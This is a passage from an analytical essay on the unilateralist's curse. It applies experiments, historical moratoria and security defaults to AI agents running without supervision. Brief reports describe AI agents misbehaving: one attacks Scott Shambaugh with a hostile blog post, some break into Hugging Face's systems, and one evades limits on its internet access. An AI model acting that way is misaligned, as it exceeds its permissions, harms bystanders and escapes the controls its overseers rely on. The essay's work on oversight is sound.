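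Before contributing, students could volunteer for an agreement that would automatically put all of each member's points into the pot, at a cost of one point per member. The agreement took effect only if every volunteer voted for it. Detemple and Kosfeld describe this as equivalent to an institution that enforces contributions with sanctions.

| Group size | Rounds with an agreement in force | Attempts in which everyone volunteered | Average contribution (out of 10) |
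|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 per cent | 37 per cent | 6.0 |
| 8 | 15 per cent | 12 per cent | 3.2 |
| 12 | 11 per cent | 2 per cent | 2.4 |

Detemple and Kosfeld conclude that agreements "almost never" form in the larger groups. That is a little strong for a rate of 11 to 15 per cent, but the drop is steep. One reason is that members of larger groups were less willing to be bound, so the whole group volunteered much less often. Volunteers there also had more trouble reaching a unanimous decision, although objectors were no more common. In groups of every size, about a fifth of the students always voted no if most but not all of the group had volunteered, but almost always voted yes if everyone had. They seem to have objected to binding themselves while others stayed free.

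Under a unanimity rule, one person who refuses is enough to block an agreement. If one person in five would refuse, a coalition of three has about an even chance of including no such person, and a coalition of eleven has a 9 per cent chance. Volunteers in a crowd would always face some people who had not joined, so a rule that needed everyone's agreement would never pass. A rule adopted by majority vote would avoid this problem, but someone would have to enforce it on the minority.

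People who had stayed out of an agreement were less likely to change their minds in larger groups, which helps to explain why the whole group so rarely volunteered. After an agreement that most of the group had joined was rejected, 45 per cent of those who had stayed out volunteered in the next round in groups of four, compared with 28 per cent in groups of eight and twelve.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested cooperation without any agreement. Groups of two, three, four, six or nine students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Games lasted 60 seconds on average, and players could change their choice at any moment. The payoffs for key outcomes, such as everyone cooperating or one person defecting, were the same in every group size, so in theory cooperation was equally sustainable in all of them.

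Cooperation still fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but groups of four or more did not. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the other players cooperates with probability 0.9, a member of a pair has a 90 per cent chance of a cooperative partner, while a member of a group of nine has only a 43 per cent chance that all eight others cooperate. Players could see how many people were defecting but not who, so they could not punish individual defectors.

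In other experiments, however, larger groups sometimes cooperated more, according to Martínez-Martínez and Normann's review of studies of voluntary contributions to a common pot. Diederich and colleagues (2016), for example, put 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found more cooperation in the larger groups. According to Detemple and Kosfeld, increasing group size does not reduce cooperation, and may raise it, if each person's benefit from a contribution stays the same, but cooperation falls sharply if that benefit shrinks as the group grows. Field studies of shared resources find the most success in medium-sized groups, such as 60 to 80 households, which are larger than any group in Detemple and Kosfeld's laboratory.

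Large groups can therefore cooperate when contributions from most people are enough. But a contribution to a common pot does some good even when others give nothing, whereas restraint in a unilateralist situation achieves nothing if anyone else goes ahead. The experiments with shrinking benefits, which had discouraging results, are the closer match to that situation.

### The case for defiance

Even if a conformity norm held, it might not be desirable. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries were hostile to them. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who would have kept the Pentagon Papers secret if he had deferred to the others with clearance to read them. Their 2013 working paper also considered Galileo, who on a strict reading of the principle should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the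 idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom in defiance of American law, would be even harder to reconcile with the principle.

Their first reply is that history may be a misleading guide, because people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. The successes were perhaps rarer but more spectacular. They offer this only as a possibility, and nobody has counted the cases to settle it.

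A stronger reply is that the curse may have done good by offsetting another bias. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act too readily would have brought them closer to the right amount of defiance. Removing that tendency would have made things worse at the time, but that does not show it would today. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that science today, which rewards originality, may have little or no bias left against acting alone.

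The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" also allows members to argue that the majority is wrong. Votes depend on such dissent, since Condorcet's theorem fails if everyone copies everyone else. But the slogan doesn't protect dissent when speaking is itself the contested act. Ellsberg's leak consisted of giving people information, and he could not have argued his case in public without revealing some of it.

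With a million people, the value of mavericks depends on how much people's errors are shared. If errors are independent, a majority will approve practically every initiative of value +1, so mavericks aren't needed to save good initiatives. If 90 per cent of the variance in errors is shared, the majority wrongly rejects such an initiative about 15 per cent of the time. A million naive actors would miss it only about 0.4 per cent of the time, because somebody would go ahead. But they would also launch an initiative of value −1 about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent under a vote that everyone obeyed. On these figures, defying the vote does more good than harm only if good initiatives of this kind are at least four times as common as bad ones, or matter four times as much.

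The anonymity and number of agent users weaken the objection further. Ellsberg faced criminal charges, and the prospect of punishment deters most people in his position, so adding a norm against acting alone might have tipped the balance too far towards inaction. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh faced no such prospect. The restraints that Bostrom and colleagues credit with offsetting the curse are weakest among people nobody can identify. A crowd also rarely depends on any one dissenter. If all but 1,000 of a million people obeyed a norm against acting, about 840 of those 1,000 would still favour an initiative of value +1, and one of them would almost certainly carry it out.

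Partial obedience creates a different problem, because the people who learn of a conformity norm and respect it are probably more careful than those who ignore it. The model assumes that an initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it, but an agent that its owner supervises carefully is less dangerous than one left to run for a week. A norm that only the more careful people follow would therefore leave the same projects to the others. For an initiative of value −2, such a norm would only do harm, since 1,000 naive actors are practically certain to launch it anyway. At −4 the norm is still worthwhile, because it cuts the chance that anyone goes ahead from near certainty to about 3 per cent.

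## Moratoria: agreeing to stop for a time

A moratorium requires less than a standing norm of deference. Participants give up one kind of act for a limited time, so someone who favors the act can comply and still hope to do it later. In terms of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a pause replaces many separate decisions now with one joint decision later. If the initiative turns out to be good, the group loses only the benefits it would have had during the pause.

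A workable moratorium covers an act that can be defined clearly enough for people to tell whether they are about to commit it. Someone knows who is able to commit it, at least well enough to reach them. Others can notice a breach, anyone who commits one stands to lose something, and the members have agreed how the pause will end. Few real moratoria have met all these conditions.

The length of a pause matters more as the group grows. Suppose each person able to act has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of breaking the moratorium, independently of the others. Eleven people would have a 93 per cent chance of getting through seven months without a breach, and 150 people would have a 35 per cent chance. Among a million people, the first breach would come after about 43 minutes on average. For the same overall risk of a breach, a group ten times as large can pause for only a tenth as long.

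### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research began with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a one-page letter to *Science* from eleven American scientists. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first was building new plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, that might give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxin production it did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other self-copying DNA. They asked colleagues only to weigh their plans carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. Researchers could therefore tell before starting whether the pause covered an experiment.

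Nobody had a full list of the people able to do this work, but the signers included Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose own results the letter cites as examples of the new technique. Many of the people best placed to run the experiments had therefore publicly promised not to. Almost everyone else who could have run them presumably read *Science* or worked with someone who did.

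Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, despite widespread consternation about the restrictions and how the group had announced them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Neither describes any inspections, so the evidence for compliance is that no breach came to light. That is fairly good evidence here, because academics gain little from experiments they cannot publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

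The signers had also said how the pause would end. They asked for an international meeting early the next year. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and reporters. Some well-known participants objected, but the meeting concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health and its counterparts abroad then issued such guidelines.

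Berg thinks the scientists complied partly because they wanted the research to continue and did not want outsiders to write the rules. He doubted in 2004 that the same approach would settle disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, where people had money at stake or ethical views that were hard to reconcile. Some money was at stake in 1974 too, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, during the pause. But the application did not violate the moratorium, and no industry yet had products to lose.

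Berg says that researchers have since run hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented danger to public health. In hindsight the experiments were worth doing, and the moratorium delayed them by seven months.

### Bird flu, 2012

Influenza researchers tried a similar pause in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That January, 39 researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals. They continued to study strains found in nature.

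This group was easier to identify than the one in 1974, since the work requires high-security laboratories and the heads of the leading ones had signed. None of the signers is known to have broken the agreement. They took longer than planned to agree on how to end it, and the 60 days became about a year. In January 2013 they lifted the pause only for countries that had settled the conditions for such work, which at first excluded the United States. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for a wider range of experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and did not resume it until December 2017. Nobody had to persuade individual scientists to observe this second halt, because most could not do the work without a grant.

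The pause covered new experiments but not existing results. A US advisory board first recommended that Fouchier and Kawaoka publish without key details, then changed its mind, and both papers came out by the middle of 2012. A laboratory moratorium comes too late for information that one person can release, so the decision falls to authors and editors. Bostrom and colleagues mention an earlier agreement among scientific journals to screen papers that seemed especially open to misuse. It had no legal force, but they think it may have helped to lift the curse.

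### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

A pause without an agreed end or a clear test of what it forbids is easier to break or reinterpret. In 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg and Baltimore urged colleagues to discourage any attempt to create babies with edited genes. Later that year, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Neither group set an end date or appointed anyone to decide whether the conditions had been met.

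In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Far more people could have done this than worked on H5N1, because many laboratories could edit embryos and many fertility clinics could implant them. He Jiankui was easy to identify once he went public, and several scientists in the United States had known of his plans. At least one says he tried to talk He out of it, but none of them raised a public alarm. Members of a professional community can therefore notice a breach in time and still fail to stop it if nobody has told them whom to warn.

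In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The punishment came under an ordinary law, a year after the gene-edited babies were born. He had also taken encouragement from a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which described strict conditions under which trials of heritable genome editing might one day be acceptable. When a norm lets each person judge whether its conditions are met, the most optimistic person decides whether a trial goes ahead, which is the unilateralist's curse.

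In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a moratorium in *Nature* under which governments would promise not to approve the clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed term, perhaps five years. Having governments promise instead of scientists makes the list of participants short and complete, but a government can keep the promise only for people it can supervise.

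### Mirror life

The most recent call for restraint in biology concerns mirror cells, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror cell would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, explains that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and crops, resist antibiotics and have no natural predators, so it could spread with nothing to stop it.

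In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to the research institute JCVI. Some of these scientists had once hoped to make them. By late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported agreement among leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

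This moratorium has had an easier start than most because those who abstain give up little. The Carnegie Endowment notes that mirror bacteria appear to offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. In the model, an initiative that is bad enough barely needs a moratorium. If its value is −6, with the usual errors, at least one of a million naive actors would launch it only about once in 1,000 tries. The warning may have worked mostly by changing scientists' estimates, since several of them had thought the goal was a good one until they studied it.

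However, agreement among well-meaning scientists does not stop people who want to cause harm. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism and that experts think one is 10 to 30 years away. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could cut the cost and widen the range of people who might try. Ireland's examples of who might try include a bioterrorist, a rogue state and a merely curious scientist, and of these a moratorium might persuade only the scientist.

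A mirror cell is easier to define than the steps towards making one. Researchers already make mirror-image proteins, some of which may become useful drugs, and the UN board's brief, hosted by UNU, rates the risks of such molecules as low. The WHO (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the cell's machinery for making proteins, because they would be a precursor to a living mirror cell. That line would restrict people who don't intend to make one.

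Detecting a breach also takes preparation. Slides from a briefing hosted by the National Academies suggest monitoring purchases of mirror oligonucleotides, the short strands of mirror DNA or RNA that a builder would need. If only a few companies make these, they could notice a project long before it succeeded, even if the people behind it had signed nothing. The pause has no end date and would lift only if a condition about evidence were met. That seems reasonable while nobody can build a mirror organism, but the pause is untested, since nobody has yet defied it as He Jiankui defied the norm on genome editing.

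### Embargoes on software flaws

Software security routinely relies on short moratoria, called embargoes. When researchers find a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers could exploit, they often tell only the people who can fix it, and everyone who knows agrees to keep quiet until a set date. The organisations that distribute Linux, the open-source software at the core of many operating systems, coordinate embargoes of up to 14 days through linux-distros, a members-only mailing list.

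In principle, these embargoes have everything a moratorium needs. Members agree not to publish the details, everyone who belongs is on a list, and any breach is immediately public. A distributor that leaks risks losing its early warnings, and each embargo has an end date. Openwall, the project that runs the list, counted 139 reports to it between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. Several ran past the limit, but some of these were minor matters left unresolved. The longest, at nearly 58 days, concerned a report that turned out to be what the public notice called "AI slop". From January to early July, most embargoes ended within about a day of the planned date, and only two ended days early.

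Both early endings were in May and concerned the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the machine. The better documented is Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's maintainers privately at the end of April and sent fixes to a public mailing list for kernel developers. On 7 May he gave the details to the linux-distros mailing list under a five-day embargo. An outsider published a working exploit for one of the flaws that same day, and Kim released everything less than four hours after his message to linux-distros, while one of the flaws still had no fix in the kernel.

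Perhaps no one on the list leaked anything. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) explains that Linux developers often fix a serious bug in public without saying why it matters, and tell only a closed group about the danger. A programmer who uses the name SiCk says he saw the public fix, worked out what it was for and wrote an exploit (SiCk, 2026, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). He had not been in contact with anyone on the list about the flaw and did not know the planned disclosure date, and he apologised to Kim. The Record reported that nobody knew who Kim's third party was, and SiCk claimed only that one of the exploits in circulation was his.

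The agreement therefore covered a few dozen distributors, but anyone who could understand a public code change could disclose the flaw. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, jericho (2026) also faults the list's side, arguing that a kernel flaw affects too many vendors for a fully coordinated release. An embargo also depends on the finder choosing to start one. According to Tom's Hardware, the discoverers of Copy Fail, a related flaw made public a week earlier, apparently did not warn the distributors.

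AI models have enlarged the group of outsiders further. In an April 2026 discussion on a public security mailing list, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel bug within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH (2026)). Another participant had seen independent groups using language models find the same flaw during its embargo. People who ask similar models similar questions get similar answers, so their discoveries and errors are correlated.

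The chance that an embargo holds depends on how often outsiders find the flaw and how many of them publish it. If an outsider publishes at a random time, after T days on average, the chance that an embargo of t days holds is e^(−t/T). The table uses three illustrative values of T.

| Average time until an outsider publishes | 1-day embargo survives | 5-day embargo survives | 14-day embargo survives |
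|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 99.7 per cent | 98 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 30 days | 97 per cent | 85 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 3 days | 72 per cent | 19 per cent | 1 per cent |

A flaw that someone rediscovers every three days is in the middle row if nine in ten finders report it privately, and in the bottom row if all of them publish. The obvious response is to shorten embargoes, and jefftk argues for very short ones. The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further and now tell anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as already public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepted this rule into the kernel documentation in 2026 (Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*). Willy Tarreau, who wrote the rule, had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He now leaves unneeded details out of his public descriptions of fixes, but another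 developer objected that this also hides important fixes from the people who need to install them (Greg KH quotes both).

Embargoes are still in use. Distributors received 22 embargoed reports in October 2026, as many as in any month that year, and the median embargo lasted five days. But the maintainers no longer try to keep a secret among a few when many others can find it themselves.

### Competing AI developers

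Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they are easy to name. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* asks why AI developers have not followed the example of the mirror-life scientists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had already published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

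The letter asked a small number of developers to stop a definable act for a fixed time. No leading laboratory announced that it would comply. One prominent signer, Elon Musk, launched an AI company that July. The letter's backers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, but they could not check training runs inside a company's data centre or penalise a company that refused.

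A single company's promise was no more durable. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reasoning is the same as that of the students who refused to bind themselves while others stayed free. A developer that stops alone bears the whole burden and may hand the lead to a company it considers less careful.

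Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI halted training and other tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

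OpenAI sacrificed a good deal in these pauses, which makes it hard to argue that competition rules out stopping. But it chose when each pause started and what would end it, and it was responding to failures in its own systems, for which it would have borne much of the blame. In a moratorium, each member stops because the others do. The microbiologists of 1974 could wait together without any of them falling behind the others. AI developers are at least as easy to count and contact, but they lack a way to verify that a rival has stopped.

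### A program that anyone can copy

Suppose owners of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw start to find it attacking strangers online, as one copy attacked Scott Shambaugh. Its developers want everyone to stop running it unsupervised for 30 days while they look for the cause.

They would first have to define the act. "Running OpenClaw" is too broad, because most uses harm nobody, and too narrow, because anyone may modify the program and release it under another name. A better rule would forbid owners to let any agent publish or send messages to strangers without approval, and owners could tell whether they were obeying it. The developers could write such a rule in an afternoon.

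The owners would be harder to reach. OpenClaw's update notes would get to many of them, but modified copies may check for updates elsewhere or not at all. No owner could agree on behalf of the rest. In 1974 the signers included many of the people doing the work, but signatures from the best-known agent developers would bind almost none of the users.

The owners who did hear of the moratorium would have to act to observe it. A biologist observes a pause by not starting an experiment, but an agent that runs in the background keeps running until its owner changes a setting. An owner who forgot would therefore break the moratorium, whereas in 1974 forgetting helped to maintain it. Each owner would also have to keep to it for the full 30 days, and the developers could not prevent a newcomer from downloading an old copy on day 12.

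Nobody could carry out the next two steps. Other people could see some of what an unsupervised agent did, such as publishing a hostile blog post, but they could not tell whether a human had approved it and would rarely learn who owned the agent. Without the owner's name, nobody could fine, prosecute or shame them. A website could ban the account, but the owner could open another.

At Asilomar, ending the pause meant jointly deciding the conditions for resuming, and scientists accepted those conditions because funders and governments then adopted them. Agent developers could also meet and agree on conditions for ending their pause, but no comparable body would apply them to people running their own copies.

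A moratorium might still be worth attempting. If 99 per cent of a million owners complied, 10,000 agents would remain unsupervised. If the remaining owners were typical, that level of compliance would prevent about 99 per cent of the harm from attacks on individual strangers, because each agent does its own damage. But it would do almost nothing to protect a secret that any one agent could publish.

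## Defaults, visible norms and reversible actions

A developer who releases an agent with cautious default settings affects every owner who never changes them, without knowing who those owners are. A message inside the program or a pause before an email goes out also affects users the developer doesn't know. These measures don't need users' agreement, so they avoid the main weakness of a moratorium.

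The value of these measures depends on whether the harm adds up, as when many agents insult strangers, or needs only one act, as when one agent publishes a secret. Stopping 90 per cent of the acts prevents about 90 per cent of a harm that adds up. When one act is enough, far more must be stopped. If 1,350 naive actors in a million would launch an initiative of value −3, a measure would have to stop 99.95 per cent of them to cut the chance of a launch to one half.

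Partial prevention works better against a few other harms than against either of these kinds. One unwanted code proposal takes a few minutes of a volunteer maintainer's time, but thousands a week could make a project unmanageable. Stopping 90 per cent of the proposals might remove nearly all of that harm.

### Why most people keep a default

People keep a default partly because changing it takes effort. They may also read it as a recommendation, or see it as something they already have and would lose by switching. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. Columbia Business School puts the advantage of preselecting one of two options at 27 per cent, which fits a rise from about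 37 to 63 per cent in the share of people choosing it.

Defaults worked better when people saw them as advice or as the status quo, and they had stronger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested one possible reason for this variation between studies, which they note was very large. In four experiments, a default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly but little or none when they took longer. This is a problem for AI agents, because someone setting one up in a hurry will probably keep the cautious default settings, while someone who has spent a weekend planning what an agent could do overnight will probably change them.

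Reflection can also protect people from a bad default. *To Self-Persuade or be Persuaded* (Krsek, Wenzel and colleagues, 2022) reports a privacy experiment in which participants who first wrote down their thoughts rejected the settings Facebook suggested and unknowingly chose the ones experts recommend.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated that correcting for this reduces the average to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence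 was inconclusive about whether there was any average effect. For nudges that provide information, the corrected estimate was zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction behind the near-zero average assumes the true effects are symmetrical around their average, which implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. But 91 per cent of the observed effects were positive, and the data fit equally well with a model in which most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot. Even under the critics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44.

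Newer work also finds little or no average effect from nudges. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate-related behaviour. But Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that a single average across such different nudges is meaningless, and this seems right. The pooled studies include one on cafeteria portion sizes, which is weak evidence about permission settings in software.

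The dispute matters a lot for harms that accumulate over many acts, but hardly at all for harms that a single act can cause. Suppose a cautious default raises the action threshold of each of a million naive actors by the size of its effect.

| Rise in everyone's threshold | People who launch an initiative of value −1 | People who launch an initiative of value −3 | Chance that someone launches the latter |
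|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159,000 | 1,350 | practically 100 per cent |
| 0.12 (corrected estimate) | 131,000 | 900 | practically 100 per cent |
| 0.68 (2019 estimate) | 46,000 | 117 | practically 100 per cent |
| 1.83 | 2,300 | 0.7 | 50 per cent |

A cautious default prevents 91 per cent of the launches at −3 on the 2019 estimate of its effect, but only a third on the corrected estimate. For the default to prevent every launch even half the time, its effect would have to be nearly three times as large as the 2019 figure. The table also makes the favourable assumption that the default restrains enthusiasts as much as everyone else.

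### Software that is safe unless someone changes it

Security updates show how much a default can matter. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Automatic updates reduce this problem because computers get the fix unless their owners act to prevent it.

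Two-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. When people had to turn it on themselves, fewer than 10 per cent of Google's users and fewer than 1 per cent of Dropbox's did so, according to *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021). Google then switched it on for more than 150 million people in 2021, which achieved much more than years of persuasion had, and reported that attackers broke into half as many of those accounts as before.

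The habit of using a required safeguard doesn't spread far. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of compulsory two-factor login at a university, asked 57 participants whether it had led them to use two-factor login elsewhere, and 70 per cent said no. A company that requires its staff to approve each of an agent's actions at work should therefore not expect them to choose the same setting at home.

Among AI agents, the clearest evidence comes from OpenClaw, which by default stays off the public internet. If two million people had installed it by January 2026, the exposed copies that Censys found that month would be only about 1 per cent of the total. That low share would be a success against password theft, where the harm grows with each exposed copy, but attackers could still take over thousands of machines and use them against other people.

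Most new users also keep Claude Code's default of asking before each action, but fewer experienced users do, according to Anthropic's figures. A default also doesn't bind people who choose their software for its freedom. An owner who finds one agent too cautious can install another or modify an open-source one, so a strict default may partly just sort users by how cautious they are.

### Showing people what others do

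Defaults work on people who pay little attention, and visible norms on those who care what others do. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, tested visible norms with 50,000 Facebook users. Each user saw one of eight announcements promoting three security features: alerts about new logins, two-factor login, and a way for chosen friends to help recover an account. One announcement was neutral, and the other seven mentioned other people's behaviour in different ways.

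The most effective version of the message gave a number. Two of the researchers told Futurum's *Using Psychology to Increase Online Security* that it read something like "108 of your friends use extra security settings", while the neutral version said only that Facebook offered them. The number led 37 per cent more viewers to look at the features. But *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* reports that, among people who looked, those who had seen the social message were no more likely to adopt a feature than those who had seen the neutral one.

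A rise of 37 per cent can also be small in absolute terms. If five viewers in 100 would have looked at the features anyway, the message leads about two more to look, and 93 still don't. That would be a shift of only about 0.16 standard deviations, which is fairly consistent with the low corrected estimates for nudges.

Sometimes a visible norm has the opposite effect. In an earlier analysis of Facebook data, Das and his co-workers found that most people were less likely to use two-factor login if they had friends who used it. In *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, Das suggests that early adopters of security tools seem paranoid and that others don't want to resemble them. The pattern did not hold for the feature that relied on trusted friends, according to Dark Reading's *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security*. Friends resemble one another in many ways, so the analysis is weaker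 evidence of cause than the experiment.

Publishing real figures on autonomy settings would help people who misjudge what is normal. An owner who assumes that everybody lets agents run unsupervised would learn that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in only a minority of sessions. The figures would make it easier to predict a majority's view of autonomy in general, but would be little help in predicting whether most people approve of a particular plan.

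The same publication could make careful people less careful. It would also show that experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones, and a beginner may assume that the experienced users know best. The psychologist Wesley Schultz and his colleagues saw a similar effect when they told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Households above the average cut back, but those below it began to use more. A symbol of approval next to the low users' figures prevented the increase, so an agent could praise a cautious setting when it shows the average.

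Whether the loosening matters depends on the harm. Suppose owners' willingness to grant autonomy follows a normal distribution, and publishing the average moves everyone a tenth of the way towards it. The number of people more than three of the original standard deviations above the average falls from 1,350 in a million to about 430. Careful owners grant a little more autonomy, but few come near the dangerous extreme. If only the careful owners respond, publishing the average does harm without reducing the number of reckless owners. This case is more worrying because someone who enjoys being ahead of the crowd may be pleased to learn how far ahead they are.

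### Warnings

A warning can do more than a norm because it can correct the mistake itself. If a warning reduced everyone's estimation errors by a tenth, the number of naive actors in a million who would launch an initiative of value −3 would fall from 1,350 to about 430. Small improvements in accuracy can make extreme errors much rarer, provided that the people who make those errors read the warning and believe it.

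Golla and colleagues tested messages urging Facebook users to turn on two-factor login, with an average of 622,419 people in each experiment. A headline stressing the user's own responsibility raised the click rate by more than 30 per cent, and a plain explanation of how the login works raised it by nearly 30 per cent. Adding the person's name raised it by 26.5 per cent, and a message that filled the screen raised it by over 20 per cent.

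The success of the explanation suggests that some people had held back because they misunderstood the feature, so information can correct mistakes as well as remind people who are already careful. But these increases are relative, and they count people who clicked to begin, not people who finished. Users' backgrounds also affected whether they turned the feature on, whatever the message said. Facebook's users were protecting their own accounts, and an owner whose agent endangers strangers has less reason to respond. The responsibility headline might still work on such owners through the same reluctance to be blamed that Lewis and colleagues observed.

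A warning that appears when an owner switches off approvals in the program reaches every owner who does so, including the most reckless, whereas a blog post about the dangers of unsupervised agents mostly reaches people who read about such dangers. Browsers warn people this way when they block a suspicious site, and Golla and colleagues report that redesigned browser warnings substantially increased the share of people who obeyed them.

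An agent's owner may face such a moment only once. For the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, it was the initial setup, so a warning would have had to appear when the operator gave the agent permission to publish. It would also have had to name a harm the operator had not thought of, such as an agent writing about people who reject its work.

### Actions that can be undone

Undo buttons, delays and spending limits reduce the harm when someone misjudges. Bostrom and colleagues write that the curse remains "in a milder form" when someone can reverse the action. Reversing mistakes still wastes effort, and bad consequences that are not obvious may happen before anyone notices.

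The effect of making an act reversible depends on who can reverse it. If only the person who acted can, reversal corrects accidental acts but not errors of judgment, because an optimist who misjudged the act still thinks it was good. If anybody can, the most pessimistic member decides. In a group of a million, about 1,350 people would think an initiative of value +3 harmful, and any of them could cancel it. Others might then restore it, leading to the "costly tug-o-war" that Bostrom and colleagues foresee.

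The person an act affects is often well placed to undo it. The maintainers of matplotlib could close the agent's code proposal in seconds without knowing who had sent it. They could not remove a blog post on a site that somebody else controlled.

A delay gives people time to reconsider. Suppose agents hold each risky action for a day and carry it out only if the owner confirms it. Suppose also that half of the variance in an owner's error comes from passing causes, such as haste or a misread message, and that this part of the error changes independently by the next day. Out of a million naive actors, 1,350 would approve an initiative of value −3 once, but about 80 would approve it on both days.

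This works only if owners look again. Golla and colleagues note that people who get used to approving login requests may approve an attacker's request by accident. One countermeasure is to show users three codes and have them pick the right one. An agent could ask its owner to pick the correct description of its next action, though an owner in a hurry might turn that off as well.

Limits work differently, by capping the size of each mistake. If an agent can spend only £50 a day and 1,350 agents all waste the full amount, the total loss is £67,500. Large losses then require many agents rather than one, so the limit does a lot of good even if some owners remove it. Similarly, if an agent can write to only 20 strangers a day, reaching a million people in a day would take 50,000 agents. Such limits are weaker if they apply to accounts, since one person can own many. A limit on each payment card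 or phone number is harder to evade.

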